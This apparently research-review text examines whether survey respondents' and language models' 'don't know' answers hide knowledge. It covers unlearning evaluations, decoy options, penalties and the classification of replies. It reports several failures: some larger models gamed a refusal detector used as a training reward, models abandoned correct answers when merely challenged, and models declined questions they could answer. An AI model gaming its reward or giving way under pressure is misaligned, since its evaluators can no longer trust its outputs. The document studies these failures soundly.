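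Jessee's result doesn't mean that a wrong answer reflects knowledge of the fact in question. Someone who names the wrong finance minister may follow politics more closely than someone who won't name anyone. Guessing might also contribute, because people who always guess get some answers right by chance and so look better informed.

### How sure people need to be

People often have some idea of an answer without being certain of it. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (Graham, 2021) explains "don't know" answers with a threshold model, in which people decline to answer when their confidence falls below some level. If a question makes everyone less confident, more people say "don't know", and many of those who still answer are less sure than they would be on an easier question. The share of "don't knows" should therefore indicate how confident the people who answered are.

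Graham checked this on 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. The share of "don't knows" explained about half of the variation between questions in the average confidence of those who answered. It explained more when the questions were similar, and more than 90% when they asked for opinions of two recent presidents and ten contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination.

Under the model, "don't know" answers also hide more knowledge when people need to be surer before they answer. On a question with three options, someone with no idea has a one-in-three chance of being right. If people decline only when they are less than 40% sure, their "don't knows" hide almost no knowledge, but if they decline whenever they are less than 90% sure, many of those who say "don't know" would have answered correctly.

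Anything that gives mistakes worse consequences could raise the threshold. In *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, Brown and Pope (2021) repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. On two of them, they again found no sign of hidden knowledge. On the third, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, respondents who said "don't know" did know more than their answers showed. Brown and Pope attribute this to the platform's quality checks, which teach workers to avoid errors. "Don't know" can therefore mean different things depending on what respondents expect to happen if they are wrong.

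### Policy questions again

Elkjær and Wlezien returned to opinion questions because the experiments behind the usual advice used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, whereas most surveys now use online panels. In late 2022, they asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered a random half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions, but those without the option did so only 10 times in 19,240. In the group offered "don't know", 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skipped question. The share of "don't knows" was 38.5% on the estate tax (a tax on the property people leave when they die), 20% on a cut in capital gains tax, and between about 6% and 13% on the other issues.

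The researchers also asked those who gave an opinion how sure they were of it. People who could have said "don't know" but answered anyway were surer than people who never had the option. The average difference was 0.2 standard deviations, and it reached 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien argue that satisficing doesn't explain this, since there is no obvious reason why people who decline out of laziness should be less sure of their opinions. That argument is only partly convincing, because answering takes more effort when you are unsure, so a lazy respondent may be most likely to decline on those questions.

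They also tested whether offering "don't know" changed the balance of opinion. If people without a view pick a side at random, forcing them to answer should move the result towards an even split. The average effect was only about one percentage point, small enough to be chance. It was larger on some issues among the least informed 18% of respondents, who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. For them, leaving out "don't know" moved the result towards an even split by 10 points on the estate tax, 7 on abortion and 6 on an infrastructure law. Opinion among the best-informed respondents hardly changed on these issues. But on three of the eight issues, the least informed group did not shift in the expected direction.

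The estate tax result is too large for random answers to explain easily. Among the least informed, 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax when "don't know" was available, and almost half did when it wasn't. Random answers alone would produce that change only if about nine in ten of the least informed would have said "don't know" given the chance. The estimate is imprecise, and with a p-value of 0.019 the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points. People without an opinion may also have leaned towards keeping the tax when they had to choose, perhaps because of something in the question.

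Omitting the "don't know" option can also distort comparisons between groups. On abortion and infrastructure, it reversed whether the best-informed or the least-informed respondents appeared more supportive. Krosnick and colleagues' advice therefore seems reasonable for issues that most people have thought about, but riskier for obscure ones. Elkjær and Wlezien later repeated some of the questions and switched which group could say "don't know". One respondent, who had lost the option on the estate tax question, wrote to them that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

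### Questions about things that don't exist

Researchers can measure the opposite error, answering without knowledge, by asking about something they have made up, since nobody can know anything about it. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it.

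*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate invented policies, and that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so. UnHerd (2021) reported a similar pattern in a survey that asked whether people had heard of a fictitious party. Among respondents who knew little about politics, those who paid it the most attention were the most likely to say they had. One explanation the article suggests is that people who have often heard about "Remain", the campaign to keep Britain in the European Union, may assume there must be a Remain Party. Such an answer is wrong but not random, because the respondent inferred it from something real.

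Factual questions can work the same way if every option except "don't know" is false. PoliticsHome describes an experiment in which people were asked who said "We shall fight them on the beaches", a version of Winston Churchill's line. The options were John Lennon, the ancient British queen Boudica, the cartoon character Rastamouse and "don't know". The share of people who chose one of the three names measures how ready people were to guess.

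In overclaiming tests, which the psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues developed, respondents say how familiar they are with a list of people, events and ideas, some of them invented. The difference between the percentages of real and invented items that a person claims to recognise indicates their knowledge, and the percentage for invented items shows how readily they claim it. Someone who claims to recognise 80% of the real names and 40% of the invented ones has the same 40-point difference as someone who claims 45% and 5%, but would look much better informed if only the real names were counted. A false claim may be an honest mistake, because an invented name can resemble a real one that the respondent has heard.

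### What is settled for facts

The evidence is strong that when members of the general public answer "don't know" to a factual question in an ordinary survey, they usually don't know the answer. When asked for their best guess, they do about as well as chance. Luskin and Bullock's experiments and Jessee's model also support this conclusion, and Brown and Pope's two successful replications make it less likely that the finding depends on live interviewers. Offering a "don't know" option therefore hides little knowledge, while omitting it causes many guesses to be counted as knowledge.

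Shen and colleagues showed in an experiment on Mechanical Turk in 2017 that those guesses need not be random. They asked about nine politically charged facts, such as where Barack Obama was born. One version of the survey had no "don't know" option and included wording that encouraged guessing. Two others offered the option and asked people not to guess or look up the answers. The share of right answers was about 16 points lower in those two versions than in the first when the truth suited a respondent's party, but hardly differed when it didn't.

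This pattern matters because Mechanical Turk is where Brown and Pope found people hiding knowledge. If caution had caused the drop, right answers should have become rarer whichever party they suited. It seems more likely that many people had been guessing whatever favoured their own side, and were sometimes right. The versions differed in several ways, so the "don't know" option may not account for the whole difference. But polls often leave it out. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% explicitly offered "don't know" or "not sure", and about half of the questions had only two possible answers.

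Biased guessing also complicates the best-guess test. Suppose 100 people say "don't know" to a question with two options, and 20 of them know the answer. If the other 80 guess blindly, 60 people in all will be right, which is clearly more than the 50 expected by chance. But if a misleading cue makes the 80 choose the wrong option five times out of eight, only 30 of them will be right, and the total will be 50, the same as chance. Nothing suggests that this happened in the study by Sturgis, Allum and Smith, but a score at chance is better evidence of ignorance when the wrong options aren't especially tempting.

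The remaining dispute is mainly about differences between groups. Shen and colleagues cite research that found no difference between men and women in the tendency to choose "don't know", and other work arguing that the answer hides more knowledge in some kinds of people than in others. PoliticsHome reports that women choose it more often and that men are readier to answer when they are less certain. If women need to be more certain before they answer, "don't know" will hide more knowledge among women. For example, an average of 3% of knowledgeable people choosing "don't know" could combine 1% of knowledgeable men with 5% of knowledgeable women. That would barely affect an estimate of the whole public's knowledge but would exaggerate the gap between the sexes.

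## What happens when language models are offered "don't know"

A tester could offer "don't know" to an unlearned model and mostly believe its answer if language models used the option the way survey respondents do. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that choose such an option could have answered the question. None of their models had undergone unlearning, so unlearning did not cause any loss of knowledge from the answers.

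### Adding "Unknown" to true/false questions

The team used 1,000 logic problems from two collections. Each problem lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to work out whether the facts make the conclusion true or false. The problems in FLD are computer-generated and take up to 20 steps of deduction. Those in FOLIO are shorter and in ordinary English. Every problem in the main test has a definite answer. Three commercial models answered each one twice, once with the options "True" and "False" and once with "Unknown" as well:

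| Model and problems | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

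On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Moving the option within the list changed that rate by at most 4.1 points. The choice was also fairly stable, since the models repeated it in all three further attempts on 66.1% of the problems they had declined. They chose "Unknown" more often, 85.1% of the time, on 600 other problems where the facts do leave the conclusion open.

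Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models picked the random word almost as often, and no rate changed by more than 6.2 points. In one reply, "Cerulean" was described as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The team concludes that an extra option triggers abstention whatever its wording.

The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation. When the team added the third option, they also changed the instruction from judging whether the conclusion was true or false to judging whether it was true, false or undetermined ("uncertain" in FOLIO). They kept that instruction when they swapped in the random words, so a model that judged a conclusion to be undetermined had only "Cerulean" left to express that. To show that the extra option is enough by itself, the team would have to offer "Cerulean" without mentioning uncertainty in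 the prompt.

### How much the abstentions hid

Ling and colleagues then removed the third option from the problems that the models had declined and required an answer. The models got 66.1% right, against 50% expected from blind guessing. With two options, the correction for guessing gives 2 × 0.661 − 1, so the models could solve about 32% of the problems they had declined. This corrected figure ranged from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and collection. It was lowest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the combination with the highest rate of "Unknown" answers. The model got 52.5% of those problems right when it had to answer, which is no better than chance, so most of its abstentions seem to have been justified.

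The 32% probably overestimates what the models could have answered the first time. The follow-up prompt also told them that the problem could be "reasoned out" and instructed them to pay more attention and overcome the limits of their ability. They had their earlier reasoning in context and could now rule out "Unknown" as the answer.

The accuracy figures provide a rough check. If a model's other answers stay the same, its accuracy drops by the share of problems that it used to get right and now declines. The models declined 34.5% of the problems and lost 19.8 points, so they would have originally got about 57% of the declined problems right. After correcting for guessing, that means they had solved 15% of them, about half the team's estimate. By this reckoning, roughly three-quarters of the lost accuracy came from lucky guesses that the models no longer made.

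The models' own explanations were of little help. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models said in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the problem was unanswerable, not that they had found it too hard. In fact, every problem in the set was answerable. The models' answers are less surprising given that the instruction had presented the option as meaning "undetermined".

Ling and colleagues also argue that the right answer survives inside the model and that "Unknown" overrides it late in processing. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each of the 33 layers in Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, the team estimated how probable "Unknown" would be if the model had to answer from that layer. Offering "Unknown" as an option raised its probability sharply only in the last eight layers. The effect was largest in the version trained on example replies to instructions, and almost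 absent in a version that had gone straight from basic text prediction to reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. But the team didn't look for "true" or "false" in the middle layers, and they acknowledge that they infer from other results that the right answer survives there.

The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A separate classifier judged that the reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of the abstentions and to the wrong one in 37.4%, which is statistically an even split. All the figures for the three commercial models also call for caution, because Ling and colleagues used versions hosted by a partner company and report that these performed very differently from the public ones.

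### Recalling facts

The true/false problems test reasoning, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. Unlearning usually concerns recall of facts that a model can't deduce, such as Maren Oskvold's birthplace. The team's 2,000 four-option questions are closer to this. Three-quarters came from science, medical and general exams, and the rest tested logical reasoning. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any of the exams.

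One reason may be that the models knew most of the answers. Another is that the instruction for these questions never mentioned "undetermined". But the models also rarely chose "Unknown" when they were wrong. On the logical reasoning exam, GPT-5.4-nano answered about 44% of the questions incorrectly and chose "Unknown" for 5.6%. So an unlearned model may not know the answers even if it seldom chooses "don't know".

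A more cautious instruction can make a model abstain far more often on factual questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. It got 63.7% right when it had to choose. The team then added an option to abstain, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. With these changes, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

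The same arithmetic as before suggests that GPT-4o had originally answered about 60% of the declined questions correctly. If it guessed blindly among the four options whenever it didn't know, it knew 46% of those answers. The true figure is probably lower because some wrong options were easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" for the engineering award. If GPT-4o could always eliminate two options, the estimate falls to 19%. Even then, adding a "don't know" option and a warning would have hidden a substantial amount of knowledge.

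Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities of its answers when it had to choose one. The less confident it had been, the more often it abstained when given the option, and at a confidence of about 77% it was equally likely to answer or abstain. This resembles the threshold that explains many "don't know" answers in surveys. The team also altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed its activations towards a low-confidence pattern, and on 7.0% when they pushed them towards a high-confidence pattern.

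But confidence leaves much of the abstention unexplained. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, not much above the 63.7% it had scored on all of them. A Llama model given the same warning abstained only 4% of the time. Two models can evidently answer "don't know" at different rates for reasons that have little to do with how much each one knows.

### The weather in California

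Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E to the four-option biology questions from WMDP and gave them to models that had been through unlearning. Models treated with NPO and other variants of gradient ascent chose it most often, which looked like a sign of real ignorance.

The team then replaced the text of option E, "I don't know," with a meaningless decoy, "I like the weather in California." A model that had picked E for its meaning should now avoid it. The original Llama-3-8B largely did, choosing E 12.1% of the time with "I don't know" and 2.4% with the decoy. After NPO, the model chose E 71.0% of the time with "I don't know" and 71.1% with the decoy. After SimNPO, the simplified form of NPO, it chose E 57.2% of the time in both cases.

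The token probabilities explain why the text made no difference. In these tests, the first token of the reply determines which option the model picks. Gradient ascent and NPO had concentrated the probability on a handful of tokens, so the model tended to give the same reply whatever the question. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which a model can satisfy by shifting probability from the right answer to unrelated tokens.

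If the favoured token is E, the model appears to admit ignorance about everything, whereas if it is B, the model never appears to do so. This may be why Llama-3-8B chose E less than 1% of the time, with either text, after gradient ascent plus retain training. General tests confirm that such models are badly damaged. On Zephyr-7B, NPO cut the number of correct answers to general-knowledge questions from 1,591 to 53 and reduced the share of instructions followed from 99% to zero.

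Finally, Gu and colleagues put the extra option in a random position among the five. A model that always picks E will then hit the extra option 20% of the time, and so will a model that picks at random. For Zephyr-7B, the results were:

| Version | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 22.36% | 19.61% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
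| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |

With roughly 1,270 questions, a gap of less than about three points could easily be chance. Only the version that hadn't unlearned anything therefore chose "I don't know" clearly more often than the weather. The version trained to say "I don't know" did no better than the rest, even though it had learned to decline open questions. It followed only 26.6% of instructions in a separate test, so it may often have failed to respond sensibly to the list.

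An undamaged model can also pick a decoy, as the "Cerulean" replies show. Shuffling the options helps to distinguish this from damage. A model that uses the decoy to mean "undetermined" will keep choosing it wherever it appears, while a model stuck on one letter will mostly stop choosing it when it moves to a different letter. Removing every mention of uncertainty from the instructions should prevent models from using the decoy to mean "undetermined".

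### Penalties for wrong answers

Examiners discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers, and a tester might hope to do the same with a model. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering pays on average when p − (1 − p) × w is above zero, which means

p > w / (1 + w)

A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 points sets it at 90%. A model that follows the rule should abstain more often as the penalty rises.

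Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 short factual questions, using an equivalent rule that states the threshold directly. At a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate (−0.8 points). Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more at higher thresholds.

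The wording that made abstention so common also hid correct answers. With a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of the 500 questions. When given a different prompt, with instructions never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right, or about 155. The questions had no answer options, so luck can explain very few of the correct answers.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tried penalties on questions with no valid option. They deleted the right answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, after excluding questions where another option could also be right. The prompt offered 4 points for a right answer and none for abstaining, so abstaining was always the best available choice. To exclude questions that a model simply couldn't solve, they looked at those it had got right in all three attempts with the full list. The figures below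 show how often the models still picked one of the wrong options. The two penalty columns use the instruction to abstain if no option is correct, and the other three use a penalty of 1 point:

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2 | Told only to maximise the score | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 10.2% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
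| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Quadrupling the penalty made almost no difference, but changing one sentence of the instruction cut Gemini's errors by more than two-thirds. Telling models to abstain if unsure did not work as well, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse when told this than with the scoring rule alone.

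However, these penalties were too mild to be a good test. With 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of w for a wrong one, a model should answer only if its confidence is above w / (4 + w), which is 11% for the smallest penalty and 33% for the largest. At every penalty, a model that is fairly sure of its choice should answer, and one that finds no valid option should abstain. Only a model whose confidence is between 11% and 33% would have a reason to answer at some penalties and abstain at others.

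Moon's thresholds went much higher, so his results are better evidence that small models respond weakly to stakes. Moon also summarises *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), in which the stated penalty barely affected how often models abstained. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Larger models can follow a threshold to some extent. Those in Kumaran and colleagues' study abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of four-option questions when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered all of them.

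Models also differ in how readily they reject every answer in a list. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right answer from multiple-choice questions and told models that they could reply "none". Across eleven models, the share of questions that a model still answered incorrectly ranged from 12% to 97.5%. Testers comparing an unlearned model with a reference model should therefore build both from the same original model and use the same wording for both.

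### Combining the controls

To find out what an unlearned model's "I don't know" means, a tester can prepare three versions of each question about an author the model was trained to forget. One offers only four towns as answers, another adds "I don't know" as a fifth option, and the third adds an irrelevant sentence instead. The tester picks a version at random for each question and shuffles the options. A model can also answer all three versions in separate conversations, since it won't remember the question as a person would. All three versions should have the same instructions, which shouldn't mention uncertainty.

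Whenever the model chooses "I don't know", the tester asks for its best guess among the four towns, as survey researchers have done with people. The follow-up should be neutral. Ling and colleagues included encouragement to try harder, which makes sense for a logic problem but makes the result hard to compare with the model's first attempt.

Suppose the model chooses "I don't know" 120 times, and 54 of its best guesses turn out to be right. Blind guessing would produce about 30. If the model knows h of the 120 answers and guesses the rest, then

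54 = h + (120 − h) / 4

and h = 32. About 32 facts were still available to the model when it said it didn't know them. Allowing for chance, the figure could be anywhere from about 18 to 46.

A reference model that never learned the facts should answer the same 120 questions, because some towns will be easier to guess than others. If it gets 40 right, the chance level is one in three instead of one in four. Replacing the 4 in the equation with a 3 then gives h = 21, so about a third of the apparent hidden knowledge came from clues in the options.

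Taken together, the results can separate several of the states that a simple count of "I don't know" would confuse:

| "I don't know" | Decoy | Best guesses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | Better than the reference model's | Suppression |
| Often | Rarely | Same as the reference model's | Ignorance, or suppression that also affects guesses |
| Often only in one position | Often in the same position | Mostly the same letter | Collapse, or a strong position bias |
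| Rarely | Rarely | Too few to judge | Depends on the accuracy of the ordinary answers |

The second row is ambiguous because a model can keep suppressing an answer after the tester removes the option to decline. Chen and colleagues instructed or steered models to abstain, and in a forced choice those models recovered only part of their original score. Best guesses above the reference level are therefore good evidence that the facts remain, but guesses at that level don't prove that the facts are gone.

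*Second Guess* (2026) uses a shorter procedure to detect uncertainty in small models. It asks a four-option question, then asks it again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. If the answer changes, even from one ordinary option to another, the procedure counts the model as not knowing. This is a reasonable precaution for getting reliable answers, but it suits an unlearning test less well, because a model that switches from "Visby" to "I don't know" has already revealed the fact in its first answer.

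### Where the comparison with people fails

Survey respondents choose "don't know" more often late in an interview, when they are tired. A model has no equivalent of this fatigue if each question starts a new conversation, because it is in the same state for the last question as for the first.

Models can nevertheless appear to satisfice. Ling and colleagues give an FLD problem with the conclusion "Kendra is presidential". Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts and proved the conclusion. With the option, it considered a few facts, missed the chain and chose "Unknown". The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps, as Krosnick's account of satisficing would predict for people.

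The likely cause is training. Ling and colleagues point out that a model may decline a question because the question has no answer or because it is hard. A grader can't tell the two replies apart, so rewarding one also rewards the other. In their tests of the Gemma family, training on instructions made the smaller models abstain more often but made little difference in the larger ones.

Rewards also affect how readily a model guesses. A model graded only on accuracy loses nothing by guessing. *TIAR* (2026) examines a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, under which abstaining scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore give very different numbers of "don't know" answers because their developers scored them differently. People also differ in their willingness to guess, but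 a survey averages over many respondents, while a test of an unlearned model has only one, whose habits affect every answer.

Those habits can also depend on wording that would hardly matter to a person. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, it answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93% of them. A developer who trains a model to decline questions about Oskvold could create an equally fragile habit. A tester should therefore repeat the questions under several ordinary instructions before concluding that the model consistently answers "I don't know".

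## Open answers: admission, evasion and invention

A model can answer an open question in any words, so the tester has to classify the reply. When asked where Maren Oskvold was born, a model may say that it doesn't know (admission), decline or change the subject without saying whether it has the answer (evasion), name a wrong town (invention), name the correct town, Visby (a leak), or produce meaningless text (noise). Admission and evasion are both abstentions, but only an admission states that the model lacks the fact. An invention may be a confabulation or a false answer that the model was trained to give instead of the true one.

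### Sorting the replies

The easiest way to sort replies is by keyword. Gu and colleagues use a detector that searches for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer", single words such as "sorry", "unknown" and "unclear", and "No." at the start of a sentence. Such rules would count "Her father was an unknown painter from Visby" as an abstention, although it is a leak, and could easily miss "Her birthplace is a mystery to me".

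Gu and colleagues checked the detector on 4,000 replies from models put through four unlearning methods, using GPT-4.1-mini's labels as the standard. Of the replies the detector flagged, 87.6% were abstentions (precision), and it flagged 90.6% of all abstentions (recall). It also flagged 2.3% of the other replies. These figures imply that about 610 of the replies were abstentions, and that the detector caught about 550 of them, missed about 60 and wrongly flagged about 80 other replies.

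The detector's two kinds of error almost cancel out in the total, but not for a model that rarely abstains. The original model's abstention rate of 1.85% and the RMU model's 1.36% are both below the detector's average false-alarm rate, so most of those abstentions could be false alarms, and the difference between the two models means little.

A judging model can assess what a reply means, but its instructions determine which kinds of reply it distinguishes. The judge in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) gives its top grade to denials that the subject exists, refusals and fluent inventions alike. Peleg and colleagues use separate instructions for leaked facts and for gibberish. Their gibberish judge flags any incoherent passage regardless of whether the reply is correct, even if the reply also contains valid information. "Visby the the the" can therefore count as both a leak and gibberish.

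Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, show how much a single forgetting score can hide. They used reinforcement learning to make small models stop revealing facts about a chosen real-world subject, after a warm-up in which the models practised giving broader answers about the surrounding topic. A judge then applied six labels, several of which could fit the same reply. The figures below are medians for models with 3 billion parameters:

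| What training rewarded | Change in benchmark forget score | Useful broader answer | Leaked the meaning | Refused or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out listed words | −0.32 | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Leaving out listed words without refusing | −0.22 | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Refusing | −0.26 | 7% | 0% | 100% |

The refusing models scored between the other two on the benchmark, although their replies were completely different. Some larger models also learned to exploit the detector that rewarded refusals. They produced short fragments about the subject, which the detector misclassified as refusals. A detector used to train a model is therefore a poor choice for testing it.

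Balbastre and colleagues' refusal label covers claims of inability, avoidance of the topic and general talk about policy, so it doesn't separate admission from evasion. Gu and colleagues' detector doesn't separate them either.

Judges also mistake inventions for leaks. In Gupta and colleagues' study, one author reviewed ten of the judge's decisions without seeing its scores and disagreed with three. In two of these, the judge had counted a plausible but false reply as a leak. In the third, the reply revealed the fact outright but scored 0.190, just under the threshold of 0.2. One reply that the reviewer considered harmless scored 0.739, so no threshold could have classified both replies correctly.

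### Asking again

If a model abstains, the tester can ask whether it means it. Gu and colleagues put about 1,200 open biology questions to each model. After every abstention they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?", and told the model to reply only "Yes" or "No". They counted a "Yes" or a fresh refusal as keeping to the abstention. Their final measure is a product:

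abstention after two rounds = share of questions declined × share of those abstentions that survive

| Model | Declined at first | Abstentions that survived | Declined after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 1.85% | 83% | 1.53% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 1.36% | 14% | 0.19% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 41% | 26.17% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU then ReVa | 60.86% | 75% | 45.42% |
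| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.92% | 94% | 5.57% |
| Llama-3-8B, "I don't know" training alone | 15.01% | 35% | 5.32% |

ReVa is the team's own method. They recorded the activations of an RMU model just before it replied to 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has. They then trained the model to produce similar activations on forget-set text.

The last two rows show that "I don't know" training achieved little by itself. It more than doubled the number of first abstentions on Llama-3-8B, but after the second question the trained model declined no more often than the original. The evidence that the model kept nearly all the knowledge comes from its accuracy on the multiple-choice version, which was 70.70%, against 71.09% before training, and not from the second question. Gu and colleagues report the same pattern on Zephyr-7B, where the training produced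 a relatively high abstention rate and left accuracy high.

### Does giving way show knowledge?

After RMU and "I don't know" training, Zephyr-7B abandoned 59% of its abstentions when Gu and colleagues asked a follow-up question. This doesn't show that it knew the answers, because the follow-up never asks for the fact, and a model can reply "No" without revealing any knowledge of biology. Gu and colleagues don't claim that it knew them, since they regard RMU as having removed the knowledge.

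The "No" is also ambiguous. The stock replies used in the "I don't know" training included statements that the model couldn't provide information on the topic or discuss it. These are evasions, so a model that gives one and then answers "No" when asked if it is sure it doesn't know isn't contradicting itself.

Models change their answers when challenged, even when the challenge contains no information. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B and then suggested that its answer was wrong, without offering another. The model abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones. When Tran instead asked it to answer again, and to change its answer only if it was sure it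 had been wrong, it abandoned 5 right answers and corrected none.

How much a model can write also affects whether it changes its answer when challenged. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small models on multiple-choice questions and varied how much they could write before answering. Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers with at most 96 tokens and 43% with 1,024, and in the longer condition the challenge raised its overall accuracy by 5.7 points. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to give one immediately, but abandoned 20% of its right answers when it could write freely. A follow-up that permits only "Yes" or "No" leaves no room for the reasoning that helped Qwen3-4B, so it may mostly measure a model's readiness to agree.

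These experiments challenged answers rather than abstentions, and none of the models had been through unlearning. But Gu and colleagues' longer test of ReVa supports the same conclusion. They asked the model about each forgotten question for five rounds, rewording the follow-up each time, and the share it declined fell from 64% to 52%, 41%, 32% and 25%. The model stopped declining 38% of all the questions. On the multiple-choice version, the ReVa models scored between 29% and 31%. After correction for guessing, this means they knew at most about 8% of the answers. Unless the multiple-choice test missed a great deal of suppressed knowledge, the model did not know the answers to most of the questions it stopped declining.

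If the model still abstains after the second question, that doesn't prove ignorance either, because a model trained well to refuse can do the same. The second question is useful for Gu and colleagues' main aim, which is to find out whether a user can rely on the model's first statement.

To test whether a model retains a fact, a tester should ask for it again, allow a full reply, and count how often the reply is right. Suppose a model abstains on 100 questions, then names a town for 60 of them when asked again, and 12 of the towns are right. If a reference model asked again in the same way gets 10 right, the 12 correct answers are almost no evidence of retained knowledge. If the reference model gets 2 right, the tested model probably retained about ten of the facts. The second question must not mention the answer, since Tran found that supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and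 95% of the errors that remained after a neutral second question.

### Asking ten times

Asking the same question several times can also help to explain an invented answer. If the tester allows some randomness in the model's word choice, an ignorant model tends to name different towns, because nothing it learned strongly favours one. A model trained to give a particular substitute should name that town almost every time.

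Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect confabulations, measures the scatter. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The tester collects K replies and uses a language model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Visby" and "She was born in Visby" count as one answer. Two replies belong together if each implies the other. If p is the share of replies in a group, then

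semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over the groups. It is zero if all the replies agree and reaches log K if they all differ. Dividing by log K gives a score between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, ten replies from each of several possible models would give:

| What lies behind the replies | Ten replies | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, asked for her birthplace | Graz twice, Cork twice, six other towns once each | 2.03 | 0.88 |
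| A planted substitute | Turku ten times | 0 | 0 |
| A suppressed fact that sometimes escapes | Turku six times, Visby three times, Cork once | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Ignorance, asked what language she writes in | Norwegian nine times, Danish once | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Collapse | "always always always" ten times | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row is the main exception to the rule that invented answers vary. A model that has never read about Oskvold can still guess a language from her name, and the guess will hardly vary. When a question has an obvious default answer, a model may repeat that answer because it was planted or because the model is guessing. The tester has to check whether a reference model gives the same answer, or whether the unlearned model gives it for other authors with similar names.

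Planted answers don't always repeat either. Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget Harry Potter. It completed one sentence about Harry's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon", but when another sentence mentioned his best friends, it called them Sarah and Emily. The answers varied because the training had used generic predictions that depended on the surrounding passage, rather than one false fact.

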